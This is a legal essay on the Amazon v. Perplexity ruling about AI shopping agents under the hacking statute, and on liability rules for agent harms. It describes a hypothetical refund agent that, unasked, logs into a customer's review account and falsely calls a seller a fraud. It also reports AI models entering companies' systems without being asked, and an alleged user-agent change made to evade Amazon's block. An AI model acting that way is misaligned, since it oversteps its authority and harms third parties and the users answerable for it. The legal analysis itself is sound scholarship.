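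The idea that a visitor needs both the user's permission and the site's came from *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 Ninth Circuit decision. Power ran a website that gathered a person's contacts from several social networks on one page. In a promotion, it rewarded users for inviting others and, with their consent, caused messages to go out to their Facebook friends. Facebook sent Power a letter telling it to stop, but Power continued, and changed its internet address when Facebook blocked it. The court held Power liable for what it did after receiving the letter. It compared Power to someone who borrows a friend's key to a safe deposit box and then walks into the bank with a shotgun. The bank can refuse to let that person back in, even though the friend consented.

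In March 2026 the trial judge, Maxine Chesney, told the parties that Amazon's case was a close call, but on March 9 she barred Perplexity's agent from Amazon's customer accounts and ordered Perplexity to destroy the data that Comet had collected. She found that Perplexity had entered those accounts with the customers' permission but without Amazon's. Amazon's employees had spent many hours building tools to detect and block Comet, and the cost of that work easily exceeded the $5,000 minimum. The injunction never took effect because the courts put it on hold during Perplexity's appeal (Ballard Spahr 2026).

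### Whose browser was it?

On August 4 a three-judge Ninth Circuit panel vacated the injunction. Judge Milan Smith wrote for the panel that Perplexity had probably not accessed Amazon's computers, so the panel did not decide the question of permission.

Perplexity had compared the Assistant to Apple's browser, Safari, which can fill in a shopper's address and payment details at checkout, though nobody thinks Apple is visiting the store. It argued that any intent belonged to the user, not the software. Amazon replied that Safari mostly displays pages, whereas the Assistant navigates by itself and is directed by Perplexity's servers. Perplexity itself had said that the Assistant "behaves like an efficient human shopper".

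Smith began with the statute's word "whoever", which refers to a person. However advanced the Assistant might be, he wrote, it "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". That line, the most quoted in the opinion, excludes only the software from "whoever". The statute also covers companies such as Perplexity, so the panel still had to decide whether Perplexity or the customer was using the tool to get into Amazon's computers.

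The panel concluded that the customer was the one accessing Amazon's computers. In 2021 the Supreme Court had described access as entering a computer system, and Perplexity had not entered Amazon's. Receiving screenshots and sending instructions were not enough by themselves. To explain how the system worked, the panel quoted a brief by Mozilla, the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) and three other organizations. EFF has since praised the ruling as a "commonsense technical interpretation" of a statute that large companies often use to bully newcomers.

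The rule of lenity also supported this reading. Under that rule, courts interpret an ambiguous criminal statute in the defendant's favor, and the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act is mainly a criminal statute even when a company uses it to sue for damages. The panel also worried that if Perplexity's access to Amazon violated the Act, customers who asked the Assistant to shop there might be guilty of conspiracy or of aiding and abetting. Smith doubted that Congress had meant to expose them to prosecution.

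That worry is reasonable, but it would have protected Power Ventures too, since its users had also helped a company that Facebook had banned. Smith wrote that the two cases differed in several ways but explained only one. In 2016 the court had focused on authorization and assumed, without discussing it, that Power had accessed Facebook. He admitted that the earlier opinion implied as much. A panel of three judges can't overrule an earlier panel, so the safest way around *Power Ventures* was to treat access as a point that nobody had argued there. The facts supported a better distinction, because Power's own computers had connected to Facebook, while Perplexity's apparently did not connect to Amazon.

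The panel also found little evidence that Amazon would suffer harm without an injunction. Amazon said the Assistant might not choose the best price or delivery method, which would spoil the shopping experience. The judges thought this too abstract, and noted that customers who had chosen to use the Assistant might blame it instead of Amazon. Only one of the security risks Amazon's expert described involved a shopping website, and it was not Amazon's.

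### What the panel left open

The ruling concerned a preliminary injunction, so the panel was predicting how Amazon's claims would turn out on the evidence so far. Smith wrote that the panel was not creating a new legal regime for AI agents. The panel left open whether Perplexity could be liable for the Assistant's acts in other contexts, including under tort law, which covers wrongs such as negligence and trespass. It also left open whether, "on a different record or new facts", Perplexity might exercise enough control to be the one entering Amazon's servers.

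It is unclear what that control would look like, since Perplexity's servers were already telling the Assistant how to navigate. The court seems to have cared more about the route the data took than about who made the decisions. Wilson Sonsini, a law firm that advises technology companies, concluded that developers of AI agents should avoid direct connections between their own computers and the websites their agents visit. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) gives similar advice. Developers who follow it would be designing around a liability test, as Grokster did. If liability depends on the route, an agent running on its maker's servers could break the law by doing what Comet does lawfully on a laptop, even though the customer would see no difference and Amazon would suffer no more harm.

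This is in tension with the Cablevision ruling, in which the Second Circuit attributed recordings made on Cablevision's own equipment to the customers who had pressed "record". Under that approach, a company could own the machine that visits Amazon without being the visitor.

The parties also disagree about the user-agent string. Amazon at first identified and blocked the Assistant, and it accuses Perplexity of then changing the string to get back in. The panel mentioned this dispute in a footnote but did not resolve it. The internetcases essay treats it as the fact that could have reversed the outcome, because a feature built to defeat a particular block is Perplexity's choice, not the customer's. That is a persuasive argument about responsibility, but under the panel's reasoning a disguised browser on a customer's computer is still the customer's browser. The disguise would matter more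 under a tort claim, or if the panel's view of access changed.

Another footnote preserved Amazon's power to control its site through its contracts with users. Such a contract helped LinkedIn in its long dispute with hiQ, a company that collected data from LinkedIn's public profiles. The Ninth Circuit held in 2022 that collecting public data probably did not violate the hacking statute. On remand, Ropes & Gray reports, the trial court found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and hiQ accepted a judgment that included $500,000 in damages and a permanent ban.

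### "Order paper towels"

Amazon asked for a rehearing before eleven judges of the court. Mealey's *Amazon Asks Ninth Circuit For En Banc Review* (2026) reports Amazon's argument that the panel had reviewed the injunction under the wrong standard, and that such a ruling should not "occupy the field" when there was so little other case law. MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban* describes a better argument. According to Amazon, when a user tells the Assistant only to "order paper towels", Perplexity's "reasoning layer" picks Amazon, uses the customer's stored login and clicks through the secured pages. Amazon argues that the customer never decided to visit its site, so "Perplexity made all the decisions and took all the actions."

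The example exposes a weakness in the panel's reasoning. It is harder to say that the user accesses Amazon when the user has named neither the store nor the brand than when the user has asked for a particular item there. Justice Scalia's test in *Aereo*, which looks at who selected the content, would point toward Perplexity when the user has named neither. Under the internetcases essay's approach, the answer would also depend on how specific the user's goal was and how much of the route the company had engineered.

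Perplexity can reasonably answer that, under agency law, a human assistant's choice of store on such an errand would count as the boss's, like the choice of courier in Desai and Riedl's example. But Perplexity can't rely fully on the comparison, because a human assistant who commits a trespass during the errand is liable for it along with the boss. Under agency law, the user and Perplexity could both have accessed Amazon, although the panel wrote as if only one of them had. Similarly, a broadcaster and a cable company can both perform the same program.

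The court refused Amazon's request on September 10, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026), and the case went back to Judge Chesney. Amazon then filed an amended complaint. It accuses Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something inconsistent with the activity of Perplexity's own servers, according to Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026). If Amazon can prove that those servers contacted its own, it will have disproved the fact on which the panel's ruling depended. Amazon has also blocked Muse, Meta's AI agent, from its store. A company that can recognize an agent can exclude it without going to court, so an agent's duty to identify itself may matter more in practice than the definition of access.

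### Where does this leave the customer?

In *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026), a guest post on Eric Goldman's law blog, the lawyer Kieran McCarthy welcomes the ruling as a better precedent than the one it replaced, although the ruling did not overturn *Power Ventures*. Goldman's added comments are more doubtful. He asks whether Amazon could sue the customers, under the hacking statutes or on some other ground, if Perplexity is not the one visiting Amazon.

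A hacking claim against an ordinary customer would probably fail. Customers have Amazon's permission to use their own accounts, and the Ninth Circuit has held that breaking a website's terms of use does not by itself violate the federal hacking statute. Amazon would have a stronger case if it closed someone's account and the person kept using it. Customers are more at risk of a contract claim. Amazon has little reason to sue its own customers over small purchases, but it could suspend their accounts, which would hurt many of them more than such a lawsuit.

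The panel protected users from being accomplices to Perplexity's access by treating that access as the users' own, a slightly odd result of its concern for them. Goldman sees no easy answer. If a website's terms alone could bar visitors, people would risk liability for ordinary browsing. But Amazon had made its wishes clear, and website owners need some legal power to keep out hostile visitors, even though they tend to claim more than they need.

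Goldman also discusses *Ticketmaster v. RMG* (2007), a case about software that let ticket brokers buy scarce seats before the public could. The facts are still unclear, but as Goldman understands them, the brokers ran the software themselves with continuing help from RMG, which relayed their requests through many internet addresses to make them harder to block. A federal court in California nevertheless ordered RMG to stop. Goldman suggests that, under the *Perplexity* panel's reasoning, Ticketmaster should perhaps have sued only the brokers.

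The two rulings do not conflict directly. Ticketmaster won its injunction on claims that included copyright infringement and breach of its terms of use. The court did not rely on the hacking statute, because Ticketmaster had not shown how much of its loss RMG had caused. RMG also put its own addresses between the brokers and the site, which Perplexity says it does not do. *RMG* suggests that Amazon could lose on its access claims and still win the case. Goldman expects courts to examine closely what each company does to help its users, and to treat the company as the actor once it crosses an "undefined and currently invisible line." He thinks this could reconcile *RMG*, Cablevision and *Perplexity*, but with inconsistent rulings and expensive defenses.

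### Contracts that software makes

Contract law dealt with a version of this problem long before AI agents could make purchases. In *State Farm v. Bockhorst* (1972), an insurer blamed its computer for reinstating a lapsed policy. A federal appeals court held the insurer to the reinstatement because it had chosen to do business through the computer.

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that every state except New York has adopted, made this approach a general rule. It defines an "electronic agent" as any program that a person uses to start or respond to a transaction without a human reviewing each step. Under section 14, a contract can form between the electronic agents of two parties even if no person knew what the programs were doing or reviewed the terms. A contract can also form between a program and a person, as when someone buys from an online shop. The official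 comments describe an electronic agent as a tool and make the person who uses it generally responsible for the results. The drafters foresaw that programs might learn from experience and act autonomously, and left courts free to interpret the definition accordingly.

Under this rule, if the Assistant orders paper towels from Amazon, the buyer is the customer, not Perplexity. The customer supplied the account and the card and will receive the goods, and Amazon could not safely accept orders from software if customers could disown the ones they regretted. These reasons hold even if Perplexity's servers chose the store, the brand and the quantity.

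Contract rules don't carry over well to the hacking statute. Agreeing to let software shop for you is enough to make you a party to the contract. The hacking statute punishes intentional intrusion, so a court has to find someone who chose to go where they were not allowed. Perplexity, which knew about Amazon's objections, fits that description better than a customer who wanted paper towels. On Amazon's theory, Perplexity can therefore violate the statute even though the purchase is the customer's.

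Section 14 covers the programs "of the parties" but doesn't explain when a program belongs to one of them. A federal statute from 2000 similarly accepts contracts made by electronic agents, but only if the program's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". In 1999 there was rarely any doubt about whose program it was, because a business that ordered stock automatically usually controlled the system and had set its rules. Comet's users set no rules beyond their request, and Perplexity can change how the Assistant shops without asking them.

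The rule could even harm the people who rely on it. If the Assistant opens a new account for a customer and clicks to accept the store's terms, section 14 may bind the customer to terms that no person has read, including one that forbids the use of AI agents.

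## Who is liable when an AI agent does what nobody asked?

Perplexity's users had asked its agent to shop, so the court only had to decide whose visit to Amazon it was. Responsibility is harder to assign when an agent does something that neither its user nor its maker wanted. Desai and Riedl mention a prominent scholar's warning that an agent told to help a student cope with a boring class might phone in a bomb threat. In 2026 Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed that AI models under test had entered real companies' computer systems without being asked to.

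A less dramatic example makes the possible rules easier to compare. A customer receives a broken coffee grinder and tells an AI agent to get a refund. The seller refuses. The agent, which runs on the AI company's servers, then logs in to the customer's account on a review site and falsely writes that the seller is a fraud that takes money for goods it never ships. Neither the customer nor anyone at the AI company asked for the post or has seen it. The seller loses $20,000 in canceled orders.

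Section 230 almost certainly protects the review site, so the seller has to sue the customer or the AI company. Because the seller would have to prove at least negligence, both have a good defense. The customer can argue that asking for a refund isn't careless. The company can argue that its software writes a new message for every task and that no employee chose this one. If both defenses succeed, the seller can't recover its loss from anyone.

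### Blaming the machine

The boldest answer is that the agent acted alone. Air Canada is famous for making this argument, though it did so less clearly than people often assume.

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travelers. The chatbot replied that people who had already traveled could apply for the reduction within 90 days of buying the ticket. The reply linked to a page with the opposite rule, which did not allow applications after travel. Moffatt paid C$1,630.36 for flights between Vancouver and Toronto and applied within a week, but the airline refused the reduction. An employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

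*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, records the airline's argument that it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot. The airline did not explain why. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, wrote that the airline was "in effect" treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity, which he called "a remarkable submission". The famous defense that the chatbot was a separate entity is therefore partly Rivers's interpretation. Taken literally, the airline's argument would also have excused it for what its human staff told customers.

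Rivers answered that the chatbot was "still just a part of Air Canada's website". He found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that customers had no reason to check one part of the website against another. He awarded C$650.88 in damages. The reasoning is sound, but it covers only part of the refund example. Air Canada put the chatbot on its own site to answer questions about its own fares, whereas the refund agent posted on someone else's site from a customer's account.

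Some businesses accept such costs without a lawsuit. Desai and Riedl mention a chief executive who honored the wrong prices that the company's AI tools had quoted customers.

### One sentence in California

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) has barred the defense since January 2026. Anyone sued over AI they "developed, modified, or used" that allegedly harmed the plaintiff can't raise the defense that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". Because the statute covers those who "used" the AI, it applies to the customer in the refund example as well as to the AI company.

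Two technology industry groups opposed the bill, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316* (2025). Chamber of Progress said the bill put "the cart before the horse" because it ruled out a defense before anyone had worked out how to divide responsibility among model developers, companies that build products on the models, and users. The group also predicted a flood of lawsuits that would discourage investment. TechNet argued that the bill risked creating strict liability (liability without fault) by removing arguments about foreseeability, careful design and user error.

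The committee replied that the bill did not change the basis for liability and only removed a theoretical defense that nobody appeared to have used in California and that would probably have failed. This was a good answer to TechNet, but it also made the bill seem less necessary. The Children's Advocacy Institute, one of the bill's sponsors, argued in *Request for Signature* (2025), a letter to the governor, that the bill was urgent because companies with unlimited legal budgets could litigate the point for years and an injured person can't collect from software that has no bank account or insurance. It compared AI to a dangerous dog, whose negligent owner can't shift the blame to the dog.

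In September 2025 the Senate added a subsection that answered TechNet's complaint. Under it, defendants may still present any other defense, including evidence about causation or foreseeability, and argue that somebody else was at fault. The Children's Advocacy Institute says the Senate's amendments removed the opposition, and the Assembly approved the final version 78 to 0. The last legislative analysis, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 316* (2025), calls the bill "largely preemptive". It notes that companies sued over AI had used other defenses, such as the First Amendment and Section 230.

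The amendment made the law fairer but also easier to avoid. The AI company in the refund example can't argue that the agent accused the seller on its own, but it can use much the same evidence to argue that nobody could have foreseen such an accusation from an agent seeking a refund. Judges will have to decide when an argument about foreseeability is really the forbidden one. The foreseeability argument should weaken as reports of agents misbehaving accumulate, because a company can't plausibly claim to be surprised by something that has happened many times.

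AB 316 probably blocks one defense that the committee foresaw, that a "rogue" AI had acted outside its duties, as an employee might on a private errand. But even without that defense, the seller still needs a rule that makes the customer or the company liable.

### Sony, Cox and Netcom

The rules that protected Sony, Cox and Netcom come from copyright law, so they would apply to a false accusation only by analogy. Under the staple article rule, the AI company would not be liable, because an agent that gets refunds has many lawful uses. The analogy is imperfect because, unlike a VCR, the agent was still running on its maker's servers when it wrote the post.

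The AI company would also pay nothing under *Cox*. Even if it knew that its agents sometimes invented accusations, it would be liable only if it had encouraged this or built a service with no substantial lawful use. Both rules concern liability for someone else's wrong, and here the customer has probably done nothing wrong.

The seller might instead claim that the AI company itself published the accusation. Under *Netcom*, the company must have made a choice closely enough connected to the particular post. The company chose to build an automatic system, and the customer chose to ask for a refund. On a strict reading, neither chose to make the accusation, so neither is liable. In *Netcom*, by contrast, the copyright owners could sue Dennis Erlich, the user who had posted their works.

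*Operational Agency*, by Anirban Mukherjee and Hannah Chang, describes the same gap in copyright law. In its example, a user asks an AI agent for a report on market trends, and the agent launches other agents that copy large amounts of protected material. The user's request is too general to count as a choice to copy, and the user didn't know about the copying and couldn't supervise it. The developer says its product has substantial lawful uses. Everyone involved can therefore point to the software's independence.

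Mukherjee and Chang would not make the software a legal person. They want courts to treat three of its features as evidence about the people behind it:

- The goals the software pursues stand in for intent.
- Its ability to predict the results of its actions stands in for foresight.
- Its safeguards indicate how much care those people took.

A court would then examine how the developer, any business that deployed the software and the user each contributed to the harm. In the refund example, it could ask whether the AI company had trained the agent to win refunds by any means, whether the agent's records included a prediction that the post would hurt the seller, and whether anything prevented the agent from publishing without approval. If the company had rewarded the agent for winning refunds and added no safeguard, it would probably have to pay damages.

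These are the right questions and help organize the evidence, but they don't settle how much fault is enough. Most of the evidence would also be on the AI company's servers, and a small seller could spend more to obtain it than it had lost. The gap may also be narrower than Mukherjee and Chang suggest. A company that runs agents on its own servers can supervise them much more closely than the user can, so it could face a claim for vicarious liability in a copyright case if it profited from the copying.

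### The Munich rule and the named operator

The seller would do better under the reasoning of the Munich court that ruled against Google. The judges treated AI Overviews as Google's own content because Google's software had composed claims that no linked page contained. Nobody supplied the refund agent's accusation either, so the AI company would have to take it down and not repeat it. But the Munich publishers did not ask for damages, and to recover the $20,000, the seller would normally have to prove that the company was careless.

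The two situations also differ in what readers see. Google displayed its overviews on its own page, whereas the refund agent's post appears under the customer's name. A court might therefore order the customer to delete it as well, and a customer who learned of the post and left it up would be in a much weaker position. The AI company could not rely on the kind of warnings that helped OpenAI defeat Mark Walters's claim in Georgia, because people reading the review site don't know that software wrote the post.

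For self-driving cars, legislatures named a responsible party in advance instead of looking for the person whose choice led to the car's action. A law on AI agents could do the same, but the result would depend on which statute it copied. The Texas law of 2017 treated the owner of the driving system as the operator, which suggests that the AI company would be responsible for an agent. Under California's 2012 definition, the operator of an empty car is whoever causes the technology to engage, which for an agent could mean the customer.

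Under a close copy of the Texas rule, officials would know whom to penalize for the post, but the seller would get no compensation. Britain's rule for cars, under which an insurer pays the victim first, would work better for the seller. But it depends on compulsory insurance, and few people would buy a policy just to request a refund.

### Answering as an employer would

Another possibility is to treat the agent as an employee. Lior (2020), in *AI Entities as AI Agents*, argues that the people and companies behind an AI system should be liable for it under *respondeat superior*, whether or not they were careless. Software can't pay damages, so liability has to fall on someone who can prevent the harm or insure against it. Strict liability also affects how much people use a risky system, because each additional agent adds to a company's expected costs, whereas under a negligence rule a company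 that takes proper care pays nothing however many agents it runs.

An employer is not liable when an employee pursues purely private purposes. Lior thinks this exception could never apply to AI, because an AI system serves the single purpose people have assigned to it and is not truly autonomous. That was a reasonable description of most systems in 2020, but it fits today's general-purpose agents less well. Lior accepts that the analogy between AI systems and legal agents may fail as the technology changes. The exception would not apply in the refund example anyway, because the accusation was a way to pressure the seller, and even a human assistant would have been acting for the employer's benefit.

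The greater difficulty is deciding who the employer is. Lior discusses a 300-pound security robot that ran over a toddler at a California shopping center. The mall would most likely be responsible, because it could monitor the robot's patrol. If the robot's designer had known about the malfunction and failed to fix it, the mall and the designer should share liability.

In the refund example, the customer assigned the task but could not retrain the agent or set its limits, and may not have been able to watch it work. It would be harsh to make someone pay $20,000 over a broken coffee grinder. Lior's own reasons for strict liability, control and the ability to insure, support holding the AI company liable. But a travel agency that used the agent to pursue refunds for its clients should be liable, because it would have chosen to run its business through software, as Air Canada did.

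Employer liability also usually requires that the employee did something wrong, and software has no state of mind. Ayres and Balkin propose that courts presume an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of what it does. They would also hold the people who design and use it to a standard of reasonable care, even where the law would require proof of a human defendant's knowledge or recklessness. Otherwise, a company could reduce its legal duties by replacing a person with a program. Under this approach, whoever counts as the employer would have to pay if an agent called a shop a fraud over one refused refund, because a sensible human assistant would not do that.

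Ayres and Balkin justify this by pointing out that the law forgives some false statements so that people will not be afraid to speak, and that a program can't be afraid. But a company that was afraid of having to pay for every careless accusation might train its agents to refuse to write truthful complaints, much as Judge Wilkinson expected websites to delete anything that someone objected to. The proposal also conflicts with the constitutional rule that public figures must prove knowing or reckless falsehood, which judges would have to distinguish or change.

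For defamation, Ayres and Balkin compare the software to a badly designed product, not a careless journalist. They say the maker should choose training material carefully, filter and test the output, and keep updating the system. A warning would not excuse a careless design. In their view, a user who publishes false output should have taken reasonable steps to check it. But they are describing a user who reads the text and decides to share it, which the customer never did.

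### A defective product

The best-known test of the product approach is Megan Garcia's lawsuit over the death of her son, Sewell Setzer III. Sewell, a 14-year-old in Florida, became attached to a chatbot on Character.AI, an app on which users talk to invented characters, and died by suicide in February 2024. Garcia sued the app's maker, its founders and Google.

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal judge in Orlando refused in May 2025 to dismiss most of the claims. She held that the app was a product for claims based on alleged defects in the app itself, such as its failure to verify ages, rather than on the ideas or expressions within it. She also declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as speech protected by the First Amendment.

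No jury or appeals court reviewed that reasoning, because the companies agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and other families on undisclosed terms. Character.AI went bankrupt in October, according to *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Dupré, 2026). Holding the maker liable can therefore fail for the same reason as holding the software liable, because the maker may also have no money to pay damages.

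The seller in the refund example could borrow the distinction between expression and design from *Garcia*, and complain that the agent could publish accusations without anyone's approval instead of objecting to the words of the post. That would be a complaint about design, much like the one about Snapchat's Speed Filter.

Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, thinks existing injury law can handle such claims with modest changes. Courts already deal with uncertain causes in medical malpractice, where nobody can be sure that better treatment would have cured the patient. He would classify inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect, for which American law generally holds a company liable however careful it was. A plaintiff who alleges a design defect, by contrast, usually has to show that a better design was feasible.

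Herbosch distinguishes people who choose to use AI from people who don't. A client who replaces a lawyer with an AI tool can decide how far to rely on it, so the developer should be less liable to a client who was careless. A cyclist hit by a partly self-driving car made no such choice and could do little to avoid the harm. This favors making the developer and the deployer (the person or business using the system) pay without proof of fault. The same reasoning applies to the seller, who also didn't choose to use AI.

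But Herbosch argues for reducing that liability in some cases. If self-driving cars prevent many accidents, most of the benefit goes to people who never pay the developer, so full liability could discourage a useful technology. He acknowledges that a reduction would leave victims with part of the loss, and suggests covering it through mandatory insurance or public subsidies. Without that compensation, the seller would in effect be subsidizing the AI industry.

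Product liability is hard to apply to the refund example because it mainly covers injuries and property damage. American courts usually don't allow product claims for purely financial losses such as canceled orders. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products that go on the market after December 9, 2026, expressly includes software. It lets courts presume a defect when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. But only individuals can claim under it, for death, injury, damaged property or lost data, so a company couldn't use it to recover sales lost because of a false post.

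### The states against OpenAI

Government lawyers have found a way to sue that depends much less on who acted. On October 14, 2026, eight states filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI (Bernard and Hendrix 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). They mainly accuse OpenAI of telling the public, and parents in particular, that its products were safe when they were not. This claim concerns OpenAI's own statements, so the states don't need to show that the software's acts were also the company's.

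The states say that ChatGPT assisted with violence and suicide or failed to discourage them, gave dangerous medical advice and encouraged delusions. They cite OpenAI's unfulfilled promise to devote more computing power to safety research and the 12+ and 13+ age ratings it claimed for its app. They also accuse the company of using children's data without proper consent.

In their suits, the states also warn that "rogue" agents could commit computer crimes or deceive people against their users' wishes, citing OpenAI's admissions about an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Iowa added a separate claim over how OpenAI tests autonomous agents. OpenAI says it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving them, according to the Associated Press's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026).

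Florida had sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June. Its ten counts include negligence, strict liability and public nuisance as well as deceptive marketing, and it seeks up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). Individuals are suing too. Bernard and Hendrix report that Tech Justice Law, an advocacy group, filed four more suits in San Francisco the same day the eight states sued, after about a dozen earlier ones.

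A deception claim could succeed even if courts never agree on who is responsible for an agent's behavior. If the AI company in the refund example had falsely advertised that its agent never acted without instructions, a state could seek penalties. But the money might not reach the seller, and the claim would fail against a company that had openly described the risks.

### Preventing the post

Desai and Riedl think applying agency law directly to software is a mistake, because software doesn't respond to incentives and penalties as people do. They instead use agency law to identify problems for engineers to prevent, such as agents that exceed their authority or serve someone else's interests.

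Desai and Riedl's solution relies partly on application programming interfaces (APIs), through which one company's software sends requests to another's. The receiving company decides which requests to accept, so a shop's API could accept refund requests and nothing else. They also want developers to train models to be loyal to their users, and to have agents explain their actions so that users can prevent or reverse mistakes.

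APIs would not have stopped the refund agent if, like Perplexity's, it operated a browser and used the same pages as a person. Engineering limits also don't determine who pays when those limits fail, but they would change the outcome under most of the rules. For example, if the agent had shown the customer a draft of the accusation and the customer had pressed "post", the customer would have been the one who published it, much as Cablevision's customers made their own recordings by pressing "record".

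An AI company therefore has two reasons to add an approval step, since it prevents some harm and shifts much of the liability for the rest to the user. The second reason could lead to bad designs, because a person who has to approve dozens of steps a day will stop reading them. That person could end up like Rafaela Vasquez in the Uber test car, taking the blame for a system someone else had designed. Before treating the click as the customer's own choice, a court should ask whether the company made the accusation easy to notice.
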